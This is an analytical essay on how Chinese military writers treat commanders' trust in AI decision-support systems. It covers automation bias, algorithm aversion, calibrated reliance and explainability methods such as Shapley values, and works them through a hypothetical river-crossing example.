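# Trust, explainability and automation bias in Chinese military writing on AI decision support

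## What does it mean for a commander to trust AI advice?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, has been trying for about ten years to bring artificial intelligence into command. Chinese officers, engineers and academics have written a good deal about how far a commander should rely on AI advice, and they describe two opposite failures. A commander may ignore good advice because nobody on the staff can explain where it came from, or follow bad advice because it looks authoritative.

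The PLA's word for modernizing through AI and related technology is intelligentization (智能化). Kania (2025) explains in *Command Confrontation*, a study of Chinese command systems, that PLA strategists see warfare moving from an "informationized" stage, which rests on networks and data, to an "intelligentized" one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go, which set off a debate inside the PLA about how AI would affect command. From 2017 on, national plans and leadership guidance endorsed AI support for command decisions.

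CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from PLA procurement requests that the PLA sees AI advice as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Kania writes that Chinese military leaders have complained since 2015 of "five incapables": some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. An officer who needs AI advice to make up for such weaknesses is probably also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

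A decision-support system is software that assesses a situation, or proposes and ranks plans, and leaves the decision to a person. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a Chinese review, sorts decisions into human-led, machine-led and collaborative ones. A commander's decision made with AI advice is not machine-led, because the commander still decides.

Suppose a brigade commander on exercise has to get a battalion across a river before dawn. An AI system takes in maps, drone reports and the condition of each unit, and produces three plans a few minutes later. Plan A uses the northern bridge and scores 0.87. Plan B, a pontoon crossing further south, scores 0.74, and plan C, which waits a day, scores 0.52. The commander has twenty minutes to accept plan A, question it, or reject it in favour of B, C or something not on the list.

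The scene is invented, but Chinese authors write about systems of this kind. Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan describe software that quickly generates plans, evaluates them and picks the best. Their newspaper article, *保持积极态度和理性认识，在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (China Military Online, December 2026), is about keeping control of intelligent systems while embracing them. They want the human to remain the last and most important "gate" (闸门) before action.

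What a score like 0.87 means depends on how the system arrives at it. Jiao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme*, sort the methods for recommending plans into four families:

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional formulas | The staff can follow the derivation | Heavy dependence on assumptions and expert judgement |
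| Search | Fast, and able to handle constraints | Poor with uncertainty and changing situations; may only come near the best plan |
| Reasoning from rules or cases | Flexible, and able to handle uncertainty | Quality depends on the rules, which take much labour to write |
| Learning from data | Less dependence on human assumptions | Needs plentiful, complete training data and a lot of computing power |

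The number on the screen looks the same whether it comes from a formula or a learned model, so a commander who wonders whether plan A is really the best one has to find out which produced it. For a formula, the commander would then check who chose the weights, and for a learned model, whether the training data included anything like this river.

The score also doesn't determine who is responsible for the result. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), an article on the skills commanders need to deal with algorithms, says algorithms are good at calculating quickly, recognising patterns and handling large amounts of information. It leaves humans to understand complex situations, make value judgements and take final responsibility.

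### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as an attitude, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. The brigade commander may think poorly of the system and still take plan A because the twenty minutes are nearly up. A commander who thinks highly of it may reject plan A tonight because a scout has just reported that the northern bridge is damaged. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, warns against using questionnaires about trust to judge how well people use advice.

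The Chinese term 人机信任, trust between human and machine, is broader than "trust" in the English-language literature. *新型人机关系下的人机双向信任* (Xie and Zhou, 2025), a review of two-way trust between people and machines, divides it into a disposition the person already has, a perception that forms during use, and "behavioural trust", which includes adopting a machine's recommendations. The English-language literature calls this last part reliance. A call for more 人机信任 in a Chinese article may therefore mean that commanders should feel differently, act differently, or both, and it's worth checking which.

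Some Chinese philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word. In *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible*, Wang and Liu argue that what people call trust in AI is functional reliance, based on expected performance. When people cannot see how a system works, they say, this reliance easily becomes a false sense of security. They propose a relationship in which human control and responsibility are clear. The commander at the river does not need to settle the philosophical question, but the warning about false security applies to anyone looking at that 0.87.

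A system's trustworthiness is how well it performs in a given situation. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a conference talk on pilots and automated dogfighting, separates actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a user perceives. For example, an attractive map display could raise perceived trustworthiness without improving actual trustworthiness.

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Taylor borrows a test for it from Okamura and Yamada that uses three probabilities: P_auto, the chance that the system gets a task right; P_man, the chance that the person gets it right alone; and P_trust, the person's estimate of P_auto.

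- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto. The person thinks the system is the better judge, and it is the worse one.
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto. The person thinks the system is the worse judge, and it is the better one.

Suppose the commander alone would choose well 70% of the time and the system 80%. A commander who estimates the system's rate at 60% under-trusts it. One who estimates it at 95% is wrong by nearly as much, but the test does not count this as over-trust, because following the system is still the better policy. On this definition, an error about reliability matters only when it leads the commander to follow whichever judgment is less accurate.

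Overreliance means following a system more often than its reliability warrants. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and overlook evidence against it. A commander with this bias disregards the scout's report about the bridge because plan A is at the top of the list. A commander may also over-rely on the system because time is short, or because following it feels safer for their career.

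Algorithm aversion (算法厌恶) is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is good. Xie and Zhou treat it as part of people's disposition toward a machine before they use it, and hypothesize that people with more of it start with less trust. An override, meaning a commander's decision to reject an output or take back a delegated task, does not prove aversion. The commander who drops plan A because of the scout is concerned about the bridge, not the machine. Experiments can test which tendency is stronger among soldiers. At least one large experiment, on Israeli military personnel, found mostly aversion, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

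Explainability (可解释性) is the extent to which a person can learn why a system produced a given output. Its opposite is a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose reasoning is not. Chinese engineers link explainability to trust. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, is a black box, which makes the resulting strategies hard to understand and trust.

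### One system, three commanders

Much of this vocabulary describes trust as a single quantity that can be too high or too low. For example, *迈向人机共生时代* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a psychological review of joint decisions by people and machines, discusses finding a balance between excessive and insufficient trust. But a balance is not enough, as some arithmetic shows.

Three hypothetical commanders use a system that recommends the right plan in 80 cases out of 100. Chen always follows it. Lin replaces 10 of its 20 wrong recommendations with the right plan, but also rejects 5 good ones. Zhao corrects the same 10 errors but rejects 30 good recommendations. In this example, rejecting a good recommendation always leads to a worse plan.

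| Commander | Errors corrected (of 20) | Good advice rejected (of 80) | Right decisions (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Lin | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Zhao | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The score is 80, plus the number of errors corrected, minus the number of times good advice is rejected. Zhao corrects as many errors as Lin but scores far lower than Chen, who corrects none, because Zhao rejects so much good advice.

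A little suspicion helps only if the commander has some ability to tell good advice from bad. A fourth commander, Gao, rejects 15 recommendations, the same number as Lin, but picks them at random. On average, 3 of the 15 will be errors and 12 will be good advice. Even if Gao replaces all 3 errors correctly, the score is 80 + 3 − 12 = 71. Lin and Gao accept the system's advice equally often, so they are identical by any measure of the amount of reliance, but Lin can sometimes tell which advice is bad and gets 14 more decisions right.

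Lin can have that ability just by telling routine cases from unusual ones, without being able to spot individual mistakes. Suppose 60 of the 100 cases are routine and the system gets 57 of them right, while the other 40 are unusual and it gets only 23 right. Lin, working alone, gets 28 of the unusual ones right. If Lin follows the system in routine cases and relies on personal judgement in unusual ones, the total is 57 + 28 = 85. (The 28 would consist of 18 cases that the system also got right and 10 of its 17 errors, which gives Lin's row in the table.) Calibrated trust therefore has to refer to the case at hand, because "80% reliable" is an average over two quite different situations.

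In war, accepting a plan that loses a battalion is worse than passing up a good plan for a mediocre one, but the example counts these mistakes equally. If accepting bad advice does more than three times as much harm as rejecting good advice, Zhao does better than Chen, because 10 avoided disasters outweigh 30 wasted opportunities. So a suspicious commander is not necessarily foolish. Lin still does better than Zhao however the two mistakes are weighted, having avoided the same disasters and wasted fewer opportunities.

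Researchers who measure reliance now count two kinds of error separately. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, defines under-reliance as failing to adopt correct advice and over-reliance as dropping a correct answer for incorrect advice. The teams under-relied in 3.9% of the cases where the AI could have helped them and over-relied in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

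The score alone would not show this, because a commander who fixed 12 errors and threw away 12 good recommendations would also get 80, despite behaving very differently from Chen. Yet 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review report the accuracy of final decisions, which on its own cannot show whether people relied on the advice appropriately. In a stricter method, the researcher records each person's decision before showing them the advice, then counts how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who began right rejected incorrect advice. Cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start are excluded. If the brigade commander already favoured the northern bridge, for example, accepting plan A is not evidence of trust in the system.

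*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode incorrect advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and chance could easily produce that difference. The study found no sign that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. An increase in appropriate reliance can mislead because people who simply follow advice more often will score better whenever most of it is correct, without becoming any more like Lin.

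### Who writes about this in China

The Chinese literature on these questions comes from roughly four kinds of author. Some write for PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. Sun and Li's PLA Daily article, which China Military Online carries, is short, addresses commanders directly and contains no data.

Staff and students at military academies publish longer technical work. *智能决策在军事体系工程的研究综述* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors at the National University of Defense Technology, describes intelligent decision-making as an important means of intelligentization. Engineers in the defence industry write in similar journals. Kania cites a 2024 article on large language models in military operations by two authors at an institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which has worked on command systems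 for decades.

Civilian university researchers supply much of the psychology. Xie and Zhou work at Beihang University in Beijing, and Wu, Liu and Leng, who wrote *Explainability Research on Intelligent Decision-making from the Perspective of Human-computer Interaction* (2025), work at a school of information management in Wuhan. Civilian and military work overlap. For example, the air-combat study by Xiong and colleagues comes mainly from Northwestern Polytechnical University. Foreign analysts tend to read the work of all these groups together. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, for instance, draws on 59 journal articles by PLA officers and researchers, defence engineers and academics.

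An article by any of these people is not doctrine, meaning the principles that a force has formally adopted for its units to follow. The PLA does issue doctrine, such as its Joint Operations Outline (Trial), whose first year in force PLA Daily reviewed in January 2022. Publication of a signed article in the Commission's own paper suggests that the argument is acceptable, perhaps welcome, but does not make it an order. When Sun and Li call the human the last gate, they are telling commanders how they ought to behave. Their article doesn't establish whether a PLA headquarters has a written rule to that effect, and an engineer's paper or a psychologist's review is even weaker evidence of one.

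## Why might Chinese commanders refuse to trust AI advice?

In June 2024 Sam Bresnick published a study for CSET of what Chinese defence experts thought was holding military AI back. Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, for articles from 2020 to 2022, read 130 in full, and concentrated on the 59 that discuss barriers to developing or fielding military AI. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The other 11 are a mixed group, and 8 of them list no affiliation.

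These authors expect a great deal from AI in the long run but are much less impressed by current AI. Some call it "weak", meaning it handles narrow tasks with clear boundaries but struggles with abstract concepts and cannot make value judgements. Most of those who discuss its shortcomings doubt that anyone can yet use it responsibly and effectively in war. They also expect that soldiers who can't trust a system will be less likely to use it effectively, "or at all".

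Only part of this concerns advice to commanders. Bresnick's search paired AI and machine learning with words for deterrence, nuclear weapons, strategic stability and weapons, but not with terms for command or decision support. It would have found an article on ranking river crossings only if the title or abstract also mentioned weapons or deterrence. The claim closest to the brigade commander's problem is that people may not trust AI recommendations when nobody can explain them. CSET attributes "deep concerns" about this to Chinese observers, but the endnote cites only a 2021 article on AI in military communication networks. Zeng Zilin's 2020 article on how the US military is adopting AI is the source for 5 of the 20 entries in the study's table of trust concerns, more than any other source. So some of these doubts are about AI in general, or about American AI, and are weak evidence about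 any system in a PLA headquarters.

Bresnick also had to infer some of the doubts, because openly criticising the PLA can damage an author's career. When an article recommended that China develop some technology, Bresnick counted this as evidence that the author thought the PLA was short of it. That seems reasonable, though an engineer who builds sensors may recommend better ones whether or not the PLA is short of them.

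The study is best read as a record of opinion in those three years, which ended a month after the release of ChatGPT. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) later analysed more than 100 articles for RAND, an American research organisation. The articles were published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals. The resulting report, *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on logistics and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but also covers the problems that Chinese authors expect AI to bring.

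### Four reasons to reject plan A

The most common complaint in the earlier study is that AI reasoning is a black box, with 8 of the 20 entries in CSET's table concerning explainability. In the river-crossing example, the commander sees that plan A scores 0.87 and asks why the northern bridge is better than the pontoon, but nobody on the staff knows. The commander then can't check whether the system has taken account of the damage the scout reported, and so can't tell whether its advice is wrong this time.

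The commander also has to answer for the result. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, points out that AI models cannot take responsibility for actions, so their users need clear accountability. A commander who loses a battalion on plan B can defend the choice much better by explaining why the plan looked right than by telling a superior that the system gave it 0.87. This could matter more in a force that keeps decisions at the top, because advice without reasons is hard to use, even when it's good, if an officer must justify each choice to a superior. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, a commentary for the online journal of the think tank CEPA, that the PLA's centralized decision-making may inhibit its use of AI decision support.

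But an opaque system can still be right more often than the commander. In that case, refusing its advice helps only if something, perhaps an explanation, lets the commander recognize when the advice is wrong.

Unpredictable behaviour is a separate complaint, although some of the writers CSET studied also blame it on the black box. Suppose engineers are already on their way to the northern bridge when a new drone report puts one enemy gun battery 300 metres from its previously reported position. The staff runs the system again, and plan C jumps from last place to first. The commander may well decide to stop consulting a system that changes its ranking so easily.

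Whether that is sensible depends on the scores. If all three plans had scored within a hundredth of each other, the commander would lose almost nothing by staying with plan A. If plan A had fallen from 0.87 to 0.40 because of one gun battery, either the battery matters a great deal or the model is unstable, and the commander would want to know which before sending anyone across. Wang and colleagues describe a related worry among Chinese scholars, that AI will make mistakes unlike any a person would make and that users will overlook them because they are hard to imagine. A commander who did notice one, such as a plan that sent trucks across open water, could easily distrust the next fifty recommendations.

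Commanders might also distrust AI advice because an enemy could deceive the system. Several of the earlier authors worry that opponents could contaminate training data or use adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. They also mention cheaper methods, such as camouflage and false targets that fool electro-optical sensors. In the later literature, Wang and colleagues cite authors who expect an enemy to feed PLA systems fake signals, maps and videos, and others who worry about backdoors, or hidden ways into the software. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute have developed a framework for assessing how vulnerable different PLA systems are.

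An AI system that is 80% reliable in tests may be less reliable in war. In a test without an enemy, the cases it gets wrong turn up more or less by chance, but in war the enemy looks for them and tries to produce more. The north bank may look empty on the drone video because the enemy has hidden a company there to make the system favor plan A, which would explain the plan's score of 0.87. A commander who suspects this has a good reason to reject plan A.

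A commander could suspect that any attractive plan from an AI system is the result of enemy tampering. A commander who always acts on that suspicion will never take good advice, and an enemy could get the same result by spreading a rumour that the system had been hacked. Some writers covered in CSET's study say that AI is harder to trust because nobody can know whether an adversary is already inside the network. Commanders can usually check the suspicion against a source that the enemy would have to fool separately, such as a scout. Sun and Li recommend something similar in PLA Daily, telling commanders to corroborate reports from intelligent systems by comparing different pieces of information.

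### Learning war from exercises

The fourth reason is the most specific to China. The country has not fought a war in over four decades, so some of the writers in CSET's study worry that the PLA lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons. Part of the data it does have comes from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of real combat, so a system may behave differently in war than in training. Li Boxia and colleagues, whose 2022 article is one of the sources for this claim, add that simulations take a lot of time and money. They also warn that even data from a real battle would be hard to label credibly because of the complexity of modern combat, the fog of war and enemy deception.

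Poor data is a more mundane problem. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some military data is on paper and units seldom digitise it, which makes it inaccurate and hard to pass on. Others say the PLA keeps poor track of what data it holds. If units also embellish their exercise reports, the AI system will be trained on events that never happened.

In the river crossing example, suppose the opposing side left the bridges alone in most of the recorded exercises, because destroying them would have ended the exercise on the first morning. A system trained on these records would learn that bridges usually survive, and plan A's 0.87 would depend partly on that assumption. A commander who took part in those exercises would know the assumption is wrong and could reject plan A for that reason.

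The objection that the system's data come only from exercises is stronger for some estimates than for others. Exercises are a decent source for how long a battalion takes to build a pontoon, how much fuel it burns and how often its trucks break down, since these depend mostly on the PLA's own people and equipment. They are a poor source for what an enemy will do. So the commander could reasonably believe the system's estimate that plan B takes four hours and disbelieve its estimate that nobody will shell the bridge. Rejecting both would mean losing a useful time estimate.

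The commander judging the AI's advice also learned to command from exercises. China has no recent combat data for its machines, and very few of its serving officers have experience of a major war. One author in CSET's study doubts that data can ever give an AI weapon combat experience or a full understanding of battle. A human commander may do better, having read military history and knowing what it is to be frightened, tired or lied to, but that would need evidence. The decision to trust the advice depends on whether the system or the commander loses more accuracy in the move from exercise to war, and neither one's record can settle this in advance.

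In the articles from 2020 to 2022, Chinese researchers propose working around the data shortage with methods that learn from small samples, transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on a similar problem), adding human knowledge to the data, and partnerships with commercial data firms. The 2024 and 2025 articles that Wang and colleagues review still describe scarce and poorly integrated real-world data as a major obstacle, with particular gaps under water and in complex air combat. In these later articles, researchers call for data from more varied operations, common standards of measurement, and more synthetic (computer-generated) data to supplement real data.

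Synthetic data helps with some of this, but not with the commander's doubts about how a real enemy will behave. A simulator can produce a million river crossings overnight, but someone has to decide how the simulated enemy acts. If that person bases the enemy's behaviour on exercises, the million crossings contain no more information than the exercises did about whether a real enemy will shell the bridge.

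### Have these doubts changed since 2022?

Doubts about data and deception have persisted, and new ones have emerged. Wang and colleagues find that many PLA researchers worry about hallucinations, false outputs that an AI model presents as fact. They also find considerable concern that some officers don't know enough about AI to work with it. Some of the analysts they cite expect AI to "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than remove it.

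Explainability, the leading complaint in Bresnick's earlier study, has no heading of its own in the RAND report's chapter on gaps and vulnerabilities. RAND also found little attention to escalation or to losing control of AI, both concerns in Bresnick's study. The two surveys would probably have differed even if nobody in China had changed their mind, because they chose articles differently. Bresnick searched for articles on deterrence and strategic stability, where escalation is bound to come up, while RAND took its articles from a set list of journals. Engineers were still complaining about black boxes in 2025, as the air-combat study by Xiong and colleagues shows.

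Writers in the military press now draw a different conclusion from the same weaknesses. In November 2026, PLA Daily published an article on uncertainty in intelligentized command. It grants that AI has given commanders wider sensing, faster calculation and more precise action, but argues that uncertainty remains in every link of the command process, in a form that is harder to see. A month later, Sun and Li wrote that deepfakes, polluted data and deceived algorithms keep appearing, and that the fog of war is getting thicker. They fear that commanders will trust AI systems too much, whereas an author in 2021 might have concluded that commanders wouldn't trust them.

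The contrast shows that knowing a writer considers AI unreliable doesn't help much in predicting whether that writer expects commanders to reject its advice or accept it uncritically. It doesn't prove that PLA opinion has changed, because these are newspaper articles for officers and the earlier ones were mostly journal articles for specialists.

### A crisis of trust?

*军事智能化数智信任治理* (Han Guangsong, Dou Weixuan and Wang Zhong, 2024), a paper on governing trust in military intelligentization, states the fear of refusal most plainly. It argues that intelligentization has set off a series of "crises of trust" (信任危机) in digital and intelligent technology, which make it hard to put intelligent weapon systems into wide use and may limit the part that intelligentization plays in preparing for war. Han, Dou and Wang work at PLA institutions (the National Defense University's joint operations college,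 the Academy of Military Sciences and the Rocket Force University of Engineering) and had funding from a major military project of the national social science fund.

Their reply draws on Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who also founded a Chinese school of systems science. They treat people, machines and the environment as one large system, and want to build trust in it through technology, law and ethics. They say humans and machines should work together, with humans in the lead (人机结合、以人为主). They also want the PLA to govern its data better through digital technology, and its algorithms better through new mechanisms. They expect this to make intelligent command and weapon systems more reliable and more usable, and to help China get ahead in the military use of AI.

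The paper is good evidence that people inside the PLA's colleges see lack of trust as a practical obstacle, and that a military journal was willing to print this view. It is much weaker evidence that the obstacle exists. The abstract mentions crises but no survey, exercise or incident in which someone refused to use a system. It is also mainly about weapons, and mentions command systems only as part of the remedy. An officer might refuse to let a drone choose its own target but still be happy to read a list of three crossing plans, since reading it commits the officer to nothing.

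Han, Dou and Wang also assume that governance will make the systems more reliable. This is plausible for some of the problems above. Rules that made units digitise their records and keep track of their data would give engineers better material, and rules for testing algorithms might help them catch an unstable ranking before a commander saw it. But rules can't make up for a lack of wartime data. If the main gap in the data is how the enemy behaves, records of exercises won't fill it, however well they are governed.

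This literature often calls for human leadership. Sun and Li (2026), for example, use the phrase 人是主导、人机协同 (humans lead and work together with machines). This principle might increase trust, because a commander who is free to refuse advice has less to fear from listening to it. But it doesn't improve the advice or help the commander judge whether to follow it.

Finally, the argument works only if trust follows reliability. Wang and Liu, the philosophers who regard trust in AI as mere reliance on performance, would say that reliability is not enough. They worry about a "responsibility gap" (责任鸿沟), which opens when the machine can't be morally responsible and responsibility is fragmented among the people around it. They want a "tracing" mechanism that links the system's actions to particular people. On their view, a commander could be right to hold back even with a very reliable system if nobody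 had settled who answers for its mistakes. Han, Dou and Wang may well agree, since their programme includes law and ethics.

### Sensible refusals and wasteful ones

Refusing AI advice is justified only when the commander would do better alone. Unrealistic training data and fragility under deception both worsen the system's performance, so they make refusal more likely to be justified. Unpredictability does so only when the changes in ranking are real errors. Opacity doesn't by itself worsen performance, so it is the most likely of the four to make a commander reject good advice.

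The commander doesn't know P_auto. Suppose the system was right 80% of the time in exercises. In war its success rate might stay at 80% or drop to 60%, and the commander alone would be right 70% of the time. If q is the probability of the drop, the system's expected success rate is 80 − 20q percent, which is above 70% when q is below one half. A commander who thinks the drop is more likely than not should rely on personal judgement.

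That commander may be refusing a system that would in fact have held up at 80%. The refusal is then wasteful and reasonable at the same time, and it would be unfair to put it down to prejudice against machines. (The calculation also flatters the commander by assuming that human judgement survives the move to war intact. If it fell to 55%, the system would be the better choice even at 60%.)

Only testing can lower q, and the writers in CSET's study are pessimistic about testing. They say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every scenario a future war might bring, that tests are expensive and sometimes unsafe, and that the PLA lacks good standards for them. They link these problems directly to trust, since people are slow to trust a system whose abilities nobody can verify. Advice is somewhat easier to test than weapons are. A staff can run the system alongside an exercise, withhold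 its recommendations from the commander, and compare them afterwards with what the commander did. This is inexpensive and safe, but it only measures how the system performs in an exercise, not in war.

Chinese military writers rarely say whether they think commanders are wrong to distrust good systems or the systems deserve the distrust, but their remedies give a fair idea. Nearly all the remedies in CSET's study are meant to improve the systems rather than change the commanders, through better data, better sensors, common standards and more testing. Most of these writers evidently believe that a sensible soldier would be right to hesitate. The articles that Wang and colleagues review put more emphasis on the commanders, because they raise concerns about officers' knowledge of AI, although an officer who understands AI better might end up trusting it less.

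Han, Dou and Wang seem to see commanders' distrust both as having a basis and as an obstacle. They want more reliable systems, but they also write of "comprehensively shaping" trust so that China can seize the initiative. These aims are compatible as long as reliability improves first. If trust grew but reliability didn't, commanders would start accepting advice they had been right to refuse.

None of this shows that PLA commanders are turning down good advice. CSET's study describes no commander who rejected an AI recommendation, good or bad, and the clearest sign that soldiers do so comes from the experiment on Israeli personnel. The Chinese articles make a decent case that a PLA commander would often have grounds for refusing AI advice, but a much weaker case that refusing would be a mistake.

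## How could a system explain its recommendation to a commander?

An engineer can make a system less opaque without improving its advice. The commander gets the same three river-crossing plans, but with reasons. Whether the reasons help depends on what the commander needs to find out before the twenty minutes are up.

The commander needs to know which facts drove the recommendation. If it depends mainly on a drone report that the north bank is empty, the staff should check that report rather than the fuel figures. The commander also needs to know what the recommendation assumes, for example that the northern bridge will still be standing at four in the morning, because people rarely question an assumption they aren't shown. It helps to know what would change the recommendation, such as an hour's delay or a bridge that can carry only light trucks. The system should also explain what its confidence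 score measures. A score of 0.87 may mean that plan A worked in 87% of simulated runs, or only that it earned 87 out of 100 points on a weighted checklist, which isn't a probability.

### Reactive, interactive and meta explanations

Wu and colleagues, the information-management researchers in Wuhan, sort explanations of AI decisions into three levels: reactive (反应式), interactive (交互式) and meta (元解释). Their review is civilian and cites work on topics such as loan underwriting and mushroom picking, but the levels apply reasonably well to a command post.

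In the river example, a reactive explanation could be a fixed account that comes with the output, listing plan A and the three facts that counted most. An interactive explanation could let the commander ask what happens if the bridge is down. A meta explanation would cover how the software produced the explanation, how often explanations of this kind are right, and what they leave out, such as the river's current if the system has no data on it.

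There is a good case for the interactive level. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, point out that the social sciences treat explanation as a social process of back-and-forth between two people. A staff officer who briefs a plan expects questions, and a commander who can't question the system has to rely on its designers to have anticipated them.

A system can answer "What if the bridge is down?" in two ways. The software can remove the bridge from its data, rerun the planner and display the new scores, or a language model can write a plausible reply without rerunning the planner. The two answers may look the same on the screen, but only the first is evidence of what the planner would recommend.

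Wu and colleagues suggest moving systems up the levels by evaluating explanations, designing the interaction, testing its effects on users, and using "heuristic intervention" (启发式干预), which roughly means prompting users to think about the algorithm. Most of the Chinese military methods described below are still reactive.

### Explaining a drone to a pilot

Xiong and colleagues, mainly at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, want to explain the behaviour of a drone that fights alongside a crewed aircraft. The drone's policy, trained by deep reinforcement learning, chooses a manoeuvre based on the state of the fight, and the pilot flying alongside sees the drone dive without knowing why. Their method finds the moments in a flight that matter, scores the inputs behind the decision at each one, and then rebuilds the set of inputs that the drone's model receives.

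A drone makes too many decisions to explain them all, so the first step is to find the key ones. If it chose an action ten times a second, a five-minute fight would contain 3,000 choices, nearly all of them continuations of the one before. Xiong and colleagues therefore cut the flight path into slices and use a dynamic Bayesian network to pick out the key decision points. A Bayesian network is a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, so evidence about one changes the odds on the others. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the network at every time step and links each step to the previous one.

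An invented example shows how such a network can find a turning point. Suppose the drone is either attacking or withdrawing, and after the last slice the network puts the chance of an attack at 30%. A drone keeps doing the same thing from one slice to the next 90% of the time. Before any new evidence, then, the chance of an attack is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Now the drone dives. If attacking drones dive in 60% of slices and withdrawing ones in 20%, Bayes' rule gives

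(0.34 × 0.6) / (0.34 × 0.6 + 0.66 × 0.2) ≈ 0.61.

The likelier explanation has just changed from withdrawal to attack, so this slice deserves a closer look. Engineers call the hidden variable "intention", but it's only a label for a pattern of behaviour. The same group had already built a network of this kind in an earlier paper on air combat, *基于可解释性强化学习的空战机动决策方法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which also calculated how important each decision was.

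The evidence has to come from the flight path. Xiong and colleagues describe ten manoeuvres by how speed, heading and height change during each. In a climb, for example, speed falls, height rises and heading stays the same. A barrel roll, a loop and a combat turn have identical entries for heading and height and differ only in speed, which falls in the roll, rises in the loop, and falls and then rises in the turn. A noisy speed reading could therefore cause the system to misidentify the manoeuvre and base its explanation on something the drone didn't do.

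### Shapley values

Xiong and colleagues use Shapley values to score the inputs at each key decision point. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide a joint profit fairly among partners who contributed different amounts. In an AI model, the inputs are the partners and the change in output is the profit. *Shapley value*, a 2024 review by Li, Sun and colleagues, describes the method as the basis of the mainstream approach to explaining AI models.

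The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every such S. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is what an input adds on average when the inputs are added in random order.

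A much simpler river-crossing model might have two inputs: A, a drone report that the north bank is empty, and B, an engineer's report that the bridge is sound. The northern plan scores 0.2 with neither report, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, and 0.9 with both.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

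The two values add up to 0.7, the gain from 0.2 to 0.9. The values always add up to the gain, which is a large part of the method's appeal, because it accounts for the whole score without crediting any input twice.

A commander who reads "drone report: 0.45" could easily conclude that the score would drop by 0.45 without the drone report. It would actually drop by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. The reports are worth more together than apart: on their own they add 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 appears only when the model has both. The Shapley formula splits that joint gain equally between them. That is fair as bookkeeping, but a commander who wants to know what would change the recommendation should ask for the score without the drone report. (If the report turned out to be false, and there was a company of infantry on the bank, the score might fall further still.)

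It is also unclear what it means for a model to be "without" an input, since most models need a value for every input. The software has to fill the gap, often with an average over past data. Suppose the northern plan scores 0.87 with the bridge standing and 0.10 with it destroyed, and the bridge stood in 95% of the exercises on record. Averaged over those records, the score with the state of the bridge unknown is 0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.83. Learning that the bridge is standing adds only 0.04, so the bridge ranks near the bottom of the list of reasons, even though losing it would ruin the plan. Although the arithmetic is correct, the list hides the assumption that bridges survive, which the system picked up from unrealistic exercises.

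The computation needed for exact values also grows quickly, because the number of groups doubles with every added input. Ten inputs give 1,024 groups and thirty give more than a billion. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of groups, so a commander should not give much weight to a difference as small as 0.21 versus 0.19.

### Rebuilding the inputs

In the last step of their method, Xiong and colleagues use what they learned in the first two to rebuild the drone's inputs, presumably by keeping those with high scores and dropping or merging others. This step changes the system itself, whereas the first two only describe it. A model with eight inputs is easier to explain than one with forty because fewer inputs could account for any given decision.

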